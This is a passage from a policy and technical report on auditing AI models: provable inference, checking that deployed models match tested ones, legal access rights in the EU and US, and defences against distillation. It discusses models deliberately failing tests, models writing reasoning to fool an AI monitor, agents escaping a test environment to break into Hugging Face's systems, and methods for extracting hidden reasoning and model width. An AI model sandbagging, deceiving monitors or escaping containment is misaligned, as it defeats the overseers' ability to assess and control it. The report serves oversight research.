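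For language models, the main obstacle has been the time needed to generate a proof. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system that Anthropic built with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT. The only earlier proof for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The figures below, for the same model, come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

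| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip, in batches of 24 requests |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

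The speed comes partly from the model's design. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the work of proving depends on the number used.

At these rates, a fixed test of 200 items is practical. If each item used 1,024 tokens, the most FlashProve can handle in one request, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 31 minutes. They would take up 3.8 GB, and an auditor could check them one after another in just under an hour. But the token limit rules out long reasoning traces and tests of AI agents that work for hours.

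FlashProve also protects only one side's secrets. The company sees the auditor's questions because it runs the model, and the auditor sees the complete answers, which a copier could use as training data. The company could release only the number of passes, but it would then have to prove that it had scored the answers correctly as well as generated them correctly. That is possible in principle but would require more computation.

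The software also needs checking. Anthropic used Claude to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match. A person still has to compare them. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

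### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

An auditor may test one model while the company's customers use another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company has a motive to switch models, because the version that performs best in a safety audit may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design. But a company could attach the same identifier to two different models.

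A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The auditor tests a model whose fingerprint has been published, and customers or regulators can later demand proof that the answers they receive come from the same weights. Participants at the AViD workshop gave this use considerable attention, and the summary describes it as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Companies also want it to detect tampering by employees or intruders.

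A company could prove a random sample of its answers, though none would prove every answer at 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time. Proving one request in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If the company secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The checker has to choose the sample after the company has answered, because otherwise the company could use the right model only for the answers it knew would be checked. FlashProve allows this because it produces its proofs after the model has replied. A refusal to prove an answer would have to count as a failure.

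Recomputation takes less computing power. Someone with a copy of the weights runs the same prompt again and compares the answers. The answers can differ even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers as they go. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and a small difference in the result can change the next token.

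*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's activations, which tolerate small rounding differences but change when someone alters the model. The checker still needs the weights to recompute the activations, so for a secret model the check would have to run inside an enclave or at an organisation that the company trusts with a copy. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) tries to make verification more efficient by adapting methods that already keep users' data private.

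All these checks establish which weights produced an answer, but customers use a larger system that includes safety filters, a system prompt and tools. A company could weaken a filter without changing the weights. An enclave that ran the whole system could attest to the filter as well. A company with a valid proof could still be running an unapproved model somewhere else. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that measure a data centre's power use, which could show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing without exposing the details.

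### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

These tools suit fixed tests much better than open-ended investigations. An auditor who receives only the total for the model that passed 150 of 200 items cannot tell whether any of the 50 failures were deliberate, because the evidence would be in the reasoning traces, which stayed in the enclave. If some were, the auditor would report that the model was weaker than it is, unless they had already suspected this and had the program count such cases.

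Investigators usually find such problems by reading something odd and following it up, which is slow if each step needs approval. At the 2024 rehearsal's pace of 28 minutes per program, following up 30 leads would take 14 hours of meetings. The mock material would not help the auditor find new leads, because its contents are invented.

Engineers can reduce these delays. A company could approve a family of queries in advance and limit the total information they return, so the auditor could ask follow-up questions without another meeting. The auditor would still have to stay within the approved family, and the queries needed to follow up on an unexpected finding are the most likely to fall outside it.

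A more ambitious approach would put an AI reader inside the enclave. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists confidential analysis by AI models as a research direction. The reader could go through all 10,000 transcripts and return the 20 most suspicious passages, at 100 tokens each, so the auditor would see 2,000 tokens instead of ten million. But the reader might overlook a kind of misconduct it had not been told about, and the model under test might write its reasoning to fool the reader. The auditor would need to compare the reader's performance with people's on transcripts that both were allowed to see.

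For now, this kind of exploration needs people with broad access. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but thought it was not yet feasible. By October 2026, METR's staff were working in Anthropic's offices. An evaluator there could turn an unexpected discovery into a fixed test. Groups that Anthropic would never admit to its offices could then run that test in an enclave on each new model.

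## The case for access required by law

Evaluators who work under a contract or test a model inside an enclave need the company's consent. Supporters of legal duties argue that a company has the most reason to refuse when it has something to hide. They want laws that require a company to open its models and records to a small number of people, and require those people to keep the company's secrets confidential.

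Outside investigators had limited access to OpenAI in 2026, after its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could pursue only seven questions, which the parties had settled in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

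Other industries already have to give inspectors access. Tlaie and Farrell point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give auditors their source code and all data relevant to the audit. EU rules on medical devices require outside assessment of high-risk products, and the assessors often review algorithms and training data.

### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators a direct power to examine models. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to evaluate a model when the company's own information is not enough to show whether it complies with the law. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate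 technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe up to €1.5 billion.

Article 92 does not mention reasoning traces, logprobs or activations. The Commission defined access in more detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If a company's staff can read raw traces, the Commission can therefore demand to read them too.

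The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the test questions secret without an enclave, but it removes the records the company would use to notice copying, so the company has to rely on the evaluators' legal duties. Outside experts the Commission appoints must protect business secrets and maintain security procedures, and the company can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent.

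Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it to respect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that this sets a high bar for regulators, while a company can obstruct them just by calling something confidential.

The 2026 regulation partly addresses that objection. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document, and may treat the material as not confidential if the company fails to do so. Article 78 also requires the people who receive the secrets to keep them confidential, and does not excuse a company from handing them over. A company could still rely on the words "strictly necessary" to argue in court that the Commission did not need its traces.

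### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out what companies should do for evaluators they hire themselves. Signing is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many companies want to sign because regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU AI Act.

Signatories to the code must have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. The evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, and must receive "adequate access to the model", which can include activations, gradients, chains of thought and logits (the raw scores that software turns into probabilities). The code also bars companies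 from storing or analysing the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission.

Evaluators get the listed material only "as appropriate". The code defines appropriate measures as those suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, whether they are best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues complain that this does not specify what a company must provide, and they match their three access levels to the three standards. Under that matching, a company could claim to follow best practice while offering only the lowest level, which would give its evaluators raw traces but no logprobs or activations.

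### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission could not enforce these rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The office asked how companies protect their models, monitor them after release and allow independent external testing, Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

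The office has not publicly ordered any company to open a model under Article 92, but it may be moving in that direction. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office wrote to the two companies about their agents' break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the office will have one of the two grounds for an evaluation. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman has also said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

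Lawyers disagree about whether the powers cover a model that a company is still testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. But the Commission says a company's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. The answer also affects models that only a company's own staff use.

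The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the office has more than 30 companies to supervise. METR's October assessment of Anthropic covered one question and took about 28 weeks of one person's work, which would occupy all 36 staff for just under a week.

### What US law requires

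US states have mostly required companies to publish documents and report accidents. The table's information on state laws comes from two summaries, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its information on the Senate bill comes from Mills. "Unconfirmed" marks points that the detailed legal text or later rules may settle.

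| Measure | Main duty | Right of outside auditors to see traces, logprobs or internals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
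| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Unconfirmed | Signed in July 2026 |
| Federal testing framework | None; companies may give the government a model up to 30 days before release | Unconfirmed | Follows an executive order of June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day | Unconfirmed | Introduced on 24 September 2026 |

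California requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but does not require it to use any. The developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. It must also keep the full version for five years, so investigators can ask for it later.

The incident-reporting rules have a large gap. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU code are supposed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May.

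Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. How much these audits reveal will depend on what auditors have to check. If auditors have to check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, the company may argue that traces and activations are outside the audit's scope.

Formally, the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation, and the June 2026 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore can't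 tell whether government testers read traces or only use the model as a customer would.

Goyal and colleagues mention federal bills that would require audits of the leading companies. The proposed AI Safety Board could instead serve as a permanent US body overseeing those companies. Under the bill proposing the board, a single violation that lasted a year would cost a company up to about $91 million, a serious penalty for a small developer but not for the largest ones.

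### Laws that favour secrecy

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company loses this protection if it publishes its traces, but normally keeps it when it shows them to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality. The law therefore gives companies a reason to control access, but not a good reason to refuse it altogether.

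Some traces may not be trade secrets. A page of long division that ends in a greatest common divisor has little value by itself, though a million such pages could train a competitor's model. *Transparent AI* (2023) similarly argues that some technical details of AI systems do not qualify for protection, and that the law makes exceptions for some that do.

None of these exceptions is designed for safety research. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to an official or a lawyer, so it does not help an auditor who finds a model that is dangerous but legal. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive is broader, because it protects people who reveal misconduct to protect the public interest and permits any disclosure that another law requires. A regulator with an access power such as Article 92 can therefore obtain information that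 a company wants to keep secret from it.

Export controls can restrict even confidential sharing. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even within the United States. If the Commerce Department classed details of an advanced model as controlled technology, a company might need a licence to show them to a British evaluator. The rules exempt the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, but not controlled technology they receive to do the research.

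Laws against distillation could add another obstacle. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues note in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) that recent US proposals explicitly target the extraction of abilities from closed models. It is unconfirmed whether H.R. 8283, an anti-distillation bill in the House of Representatives, would exempt safety or security research.

An anti-distillation law that forbids only training a rival model on stolen outputs would not affect most auditors, but one that forbids sending prompts in bulk or extracting a model's hidden reasoning could cover ordinary safety tests, and researchers would then need an explicit exemption. The safe harbours that researchers have asked companies to grant would not be enough, because a company cannot promise that the government won't prosecute.

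Congress should not rely on officials to add legal protection for researchers later. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt researchers who study generative AI from the US ban on circumventing copy protection. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban.

### Four legal devices and one reasoning trace

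Courts, merging companies, bank regulators and accident investigators all have ways to use secrets without making them public. To see how these methods might work for AI, suppose a model has scored badly on a weapons test and an auditor wants to know whether it failed on purpose. The only evidence is one sentence somewhere in 10,000 reasoning traces of 1,000 tokens each.

In US lawsuits, a judge can issue a protective order that allows only named lawyers and experts to see a trade secret. If the secret is software, its owner typically puts the source code on an offline computer in a locked room. The other side's experts read it there and may print only short extracts. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed to inspect its training data on similar terms.

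A source-code room would protect traces even better than it protects code. An expert might remember an algorithm and use it elsewhere, but nobody can memorise millions of tokens of training data. Finding the relevant sentence would be harder, because a person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 500 hours to read all the traces. The judge would have to let the auditor run search software or an AI reader in the room, and perhaps take away more than a few pages if the evidence was a pattern across many traces.

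Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other before a merger closes, so companies that plan to merge use a clean team. The team, often made up of outside advisers, studies both companies' prices and customers and gives the managers only summaries. The Commission uses a similar arrangement in cases where it may fine an AI company. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts, but not its employees, can read other firms' secrets in the case file. The lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation.

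A clean team could read the 10,000 traces and report how many contained a plan to fail. But the team would have to judge whether the exact words of a sentence amount to a plan, and everyone outside the team would have to accept that judgment. The rule about evaluators' later jobs would be more useful for protecting a model's architecture, which an evaluator could remember and share with a rival.

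The findings of US bank examiners, known as confidential supervisory information, belong to the regulator, and the bank may not publish them. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can go to prison. Examiners with the powers of bank examiners could search every trace with any software they chose, so they would have the best chance of finding the sentence. But under rules as strict as those for banks, the company could not publish the finding, and the public would learn of it only if the regulator disclosed it.

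Air-accident law offers a better way to publish the evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board may not release cockpit voice recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Congress made this rule to protect pilots' privacy, but it would also work well for reasoning traces. Publishing only the sentence in which the model planned to fail would give readers the crucial evidence while leaving almost nothing to train on for anyone trying to copy the model.

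Someone must also decide which claims of secrecy are genuine. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a case that began when a phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right to an explanation. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses the case as a model for AI. If lawmakers applied the same principle to audits, a company could still ask for a redaction, but a public body would decide whether to allow it, whereas Anthropic makes that decision under its contract with METR.

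### Leaks, capture and outdated rules

Opponents of compulsory access can point out that governments are bad at keeping secrets. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people, most of whom had applied for background checks. A regulator that held the weights of several leading models would be an even more attractive target.

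But the regulator doesn't have to hold them, because the Commission can test a model through an API or work on the company's own systems. A government might also want to use a model's hacking abilities itself, and secure computers would not prevent that. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by keeping the regulator separate from the intelligence services and forbidding it to use what it learns for any other purpose. The Commission already sets this kind of limit on what outside lawyers may do with documents from its case files.

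Companies may also gain too much influence over the people who inspect them, a problem known as capture. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

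Strict rules on independence make it harder to appoint experienced evaluators while the field is small. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, including companies other than the one under evaluation. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with OpenAI. Such an agreement does not automatically disqualify them, but the evaluators who know these companies best will face the most questions about their independence. The Commission may have to train its own staff or recruit academics with less experience of unreleased models.

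A law that guaranteed access to reasoning traces could also lose much of its value if companies built models that could think at length without writing anything down. A right to the same access as employees adapts better, because it expands whenever staff get a new way to look inside the model. Goyal and colleagues add that auditors need enough data and computing power as well as access. The Commission can set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond, which should make it harder for a company to formally comply while slowing the tests down.

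A company could still leave auditors without evidence, for instance by deleting its traces after a few days or not giving its own staff tools to read them. Neither a list of materials nor a right to the same access as employees would recover deleted traces. To prevent such deletion, lawmakers would have to require companies to keep traces from safety tests and serious incidents for a fixed period, as California already does for the full versions of redacted documents.

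## Does withholding stop distillation?

Withholding has made distillation slower and more expensive but has not stopped it. A copier who can't get a model's reasoning traces can still train on its answers and summaries, and experiments in 2026 showed that a student model can learn a great deal from these. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported large falls in the extraction of hidden reasoning, but neither has published a measurement of how much this has weakened rivals' models.

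### How logprobs revealed a model's width

Withholding has worked best against a leak that involved logprobs, the scores a model outputs for possible next tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that outsiders could use these scores to work out a model's hidden width, the number of values it uses internally to represent each token. Companies keep the width secret because it helps rivals estimate a model's size. In a standard design, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters in each layer.

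The leak comes from the last step of the model's calculation. The model has by then reduced everything it has read to a list of *d* numbers, the hidden vector *h*. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of numbers, the matrix *W*, to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *d* may be only a few thousand. The model calculates every token's score from those *d* numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

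Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden width of two. Its matrix sets the score for "food" to the first hidden number, the score for "water" to the second, and the score for "milk" to their sum. The hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0) produce the scores (2, 1, 3), (1, 3, 4) and (4, 0, 4). Someone who sees only the scores can notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, so each set contains just two independent numbers and the hidden width is two.

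For a real model, the observer puts the scores from many prompts into a table and calculates its rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. The rank rises as the observer adds prompts, until it reaches *d* and stops. Logprobs reveal nearly the same thing as logits, because the software produces them by subtracting the same number from every logit in a reply.

Carlini and colleagues confirmed that two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, have widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the whole final matrix of each for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. OpenAI's interface reported logprobs only for the few most likely tokens, but customers could raise any token's score until it was among them and its logprob was reported. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI stopped these adjustments from affecting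 the logprobs it reports. Google also changed its interface.

OpenAI fixed this leak with a narrow restriction that still lets its interface return logprobs for the text of an answer. The research gives only limited support for hiding logprobs to prevent distillation. Knowing a model's width does not give a rival any of the model's skills, and Carlini and colleagues did not test how much logprobs would help someone train a copy.

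### How much a student can learn without the traces

OpenAI's November 2026 experiment supports hiding traces. Student models trained on exact traces beat those trained on summaries in coding and defensive security work. O'Shei reports that this advantage remained even after a light round of reinforcement learning, but does not say how large it was.

In Anthropic's similar experiment, 许 reports, the student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on full traces and 71.8% after training on summaries. The benchmark contains 500 software bugs, so the student trained on full traces fixed about 43 more. To judge how well the summaries protected Claude, readers would also need the student's score before it trained on any of Claude's output. If it started at 70%, hiding the traces prevented most of the gain that full traces would have provided. If it started at 50%, the summaries alone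 provided more than two-thirds of that gain.

A copier can also expand summaries into longer reasoning before training on them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, call this trace inversion. They trained a model to turn short summaries into full traces, using an open model whose traces anyone can read. The trained model then wrote plausible reasoning to go with a closed model's answers and summaries.

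The small student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores 71.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with no extra training. In the March 2026 version of the paper, training on these reconstructed traces raised its score to 77.6%, while training on the answers and summaries alone lowered it to 56.8%. The difference of about 21 points overstates what the student learned from the traces, which raised its score by about six points over the untrained model.

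A later result gives stronger evidence that skills can pass from a closed model to a student in this way. On JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics questions, the Qwen student scored 31.6% after training on traces reconstructed from the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers had built the reconstruction model with help from a much weaker open model. When they trained the student on the weaker model's own traces, it scored 19.7%. The difference probably came from GPT-5.4 mini, although OpenAI had never shown that model's reasoning.

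Reconstructed traces can be useful without matching the originals. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces they could read. The reconstructions were about 81% as long as the originals, with a word-overlap score of about 53 out of 100. Without the summaries, the score fell only to 49, although the researchers say overlap scores understate how much summaries help.

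Although a copier can use an invented trace to teach the student a workable route to the answer, that trace is useless to an auditor who wants to know why the model gave that answer. Replacing traces with summaries therefore deprives auditors of something that copiers can partly rebuild.

Javaheri and colleagues found that further training can make up for poor reconstructions. They used a simpler method to reconstruct traces from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, trained student models on them, and then gave the students reinforcement learning. In a test with an open teacher model, students trained on reconstructed traces at first did worse than those trained on the originals, but reinforcement learning essentially closed the gap. The results for Claude and GPT-5 mini were similar. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for Gemini because Google had fixed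 the weakness that would have let them obtain its full traces.

Rough traces can be enough because reinforcement learning can build on a few successes. If a student fails a problem in all of several hundred attempts, there is no success to reward, but if imitating a rough trace leads it to solve the problem even five times, reinforcement learning can make those solutions more common. Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier tests of defences, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, stopped before the reinforcement learning stage.

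OpenAI's students trained on exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with this finding. But OpenAI used only a light round of it, and O'Shei does not mention any attempt to expand the summaries first. The tasks also differed, since Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics. They also lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on students with more than three billion parameters, while a rival company could train a far larger one. OpenAI's result shows that hiding traces makes copying harder, but a copier who can do more training may be able to close much of the gap.

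### The recovery of encrypted traces, and the later figures

In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that copiers had another option, because outsiders could recover encrypted reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For most of the 120 programming problems tested, the recovered text was close in length to the reasoning that the companies had counted for billing, which suggests that little was missing.

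The weakness also put customers at risk. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI models without knowing what the encrypted parts contain. The researchers recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information from 315,320 encrypted blocks in these public logs.

Google had already blocked this kind of extraction when Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, but a variant still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Anthropic and OpenAI have since fixed the problem, at least on their newer models, by tying traces to the conversations that produced them.

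OpenAI's best-known figure for its new defences is the fall in successful extractions from 54.0% to 0.2%. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), both numbers are averages from the company's own tests of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) also gives figures for reasoning about the current request and reports that OpenAI tested with six attack models. Anthropic's figure is a fall of 90% to 99% in the reasoning that distillers actually extracted.

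| Measure | Before | After | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: test attacks that extracted reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | New kinds of attack; training on summaries and answers |
| OpenAI: test attacks that extracted reasoning about the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | The same |
| Anthropic: reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, with the earlier amount set at 100 | 100 | 1 to 10 | Copying that Anthropic did not detect; training on summaries and answers |

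A copier will use whichever method works best, so the best success rate matters more than the 270-fold improvement in the first row. The best rate in these tests fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a 60-fold improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts in two days. If each had been one attempt at extraction, a 54.0% success rate would have produced 8,640 traces, compared with 144 at 0.9%. At the lower rate, a copier would need far more accounts to collect the same number of traces, and each failed attempt would give OpenAI another chance to notice.

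This calculation assumes that real copiers are no more skilled than OpenAI's attack models. A company can test only the methods it knows about, and Johnson reports that OpenAI called the method behind the July campaign "novel". Copiers are also still trying, and DoNews reports that OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

Anthropic's figure describes real campaigns, so it is better evidence of what copiers now manage to take. But the company's headline claim is about "data harvested", while Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". A copier who gave up on hidden reasoning and collected a million answers and summaries instead would lower this number.

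Anthropic also can't count copying that it doesn't detect. Suppose copiers were taking 110 billion tokens of reasoning and Anthropic detected 100 billion of them. If the detected part fell to 5 billion and the undetected 10 billion stayed the same, Anthropic would report a fall of 95%, although the true fall would be 86%. Copiers may also have moved to other companies. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that attackers can switch to models with weaker protection.

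Refusing to answer is harder to get around than hiding the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which block cybersecurity questions, foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's cyber skills. The rival had no answers or summaries from which to reconstruct the reasoning. But refusing also denies help to honest security staff, and few customers would pay for a coding model that refused to write code, so a company can practically refuse only on a few dangerous subjects.

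### Altering the reasoning instead of hiding it

Some researchers want companies to show reasoning that people can read but that makes poor training material. The best-known method is *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). Before the model writes each token, software estimates how much a student would suffer from training on each of the possible tokens. It makes this estimate with a small stand-in student, because the company can't see the copier's model. It then raises the probability of the harmful tokens:

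$$p'(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's ordinary probability for a token, Δ(*x*) is the estimated harm to a student, and λ sets the strength of the effect. In the earlier example, "Take the tablet with", the teacher gave "food" a probability of 0.70, "water" 0.25 and "milk" 0.05. If the harm scores are 0, 1 and 2 and λ is 1, the new probabilities are about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. A student trained on this output would recommend milk far too often, but the teacher would also give paying customers that answer about four times as often as before.

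Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of alteration, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, students trained on the altered traces performed worse than a student trained on unaltered traces. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as that student. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but an 86% loss also makes the teacher useless to customers. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

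Trace rewriting mostly avoids this problem. The model reasons and answers normally, and software rewrites the trace before anyone sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting meant to make the trace less useful for training and to plant a watermark that the company can later detect in any model trained on it. Since the answer is already complete, the rewriting doesn't have to change it. In the paper's experiments, a simple instruction to rewrite the trace weakened student models without making the teacher less accurate.

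A reliable watermark would be valuable even if it did not prevent copying. Accusations of distillation now rest mainly on account records that only the companies and their partners can check. With a watermark, an outside expert could test the accused company's model directly. But copiers can paraphrase text before training on it, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that rephrasing often destroys such subtle patterns.

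Tests of these defences may also use copiers that are more passive than real ones. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) tested student models that adapted to a defence by giving more weight to the most useful examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, these students recovered substantially more ability than ordinary ones. The paper also proposes a defence that needs less computation and uses a stand-in student to identify and suppress the outputs that would teach a copier most. Even with this defence, it concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

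An auditor who reads an altered trace is not reading the model's own reasoning. With antidistillation sampling, the model continues from the altered words, but the auditor is studying a deliberately distorted version of the model, which may make mistakes that the ordinary version would not. With trace rewriting, the text the auditor reads played no part in producing the answer. If the rewriting removed a plan to fail a test, the auditor would see nothing suspicious. A company that alters traces would need to keep the originals for its auditors and warn other researchers that the reasoning they see may not be genuine.

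### How much distillation helps rivals

Companies have more reason to hide things from auditors if distillation helps rivals a great deal, and they say it does. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, as saying that distillation was part of the reason for their progress. CNAS (2026) lists it as one of three ways for China to close the gap, along with industrial espionage and getting more computing power. None of them says how large a part distillation plays.

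There is good reason to expect distillation to give a developer some benefit. Toner told the Senate that the volume of high-quality training data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes, and distillation produces such data automatically. But a developer can also get data from its own models, paid experts or open models, so the benefit of distillation depends on how much better the stolen data is than these alternatives.

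Nathan Lambert accepts that distillation helps but doubts that the size of a campaign shows how much. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that the estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens from the February campaigns could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, contained 20 billion tokens. But the estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the average was 1,000, the total would be about 16 billion.

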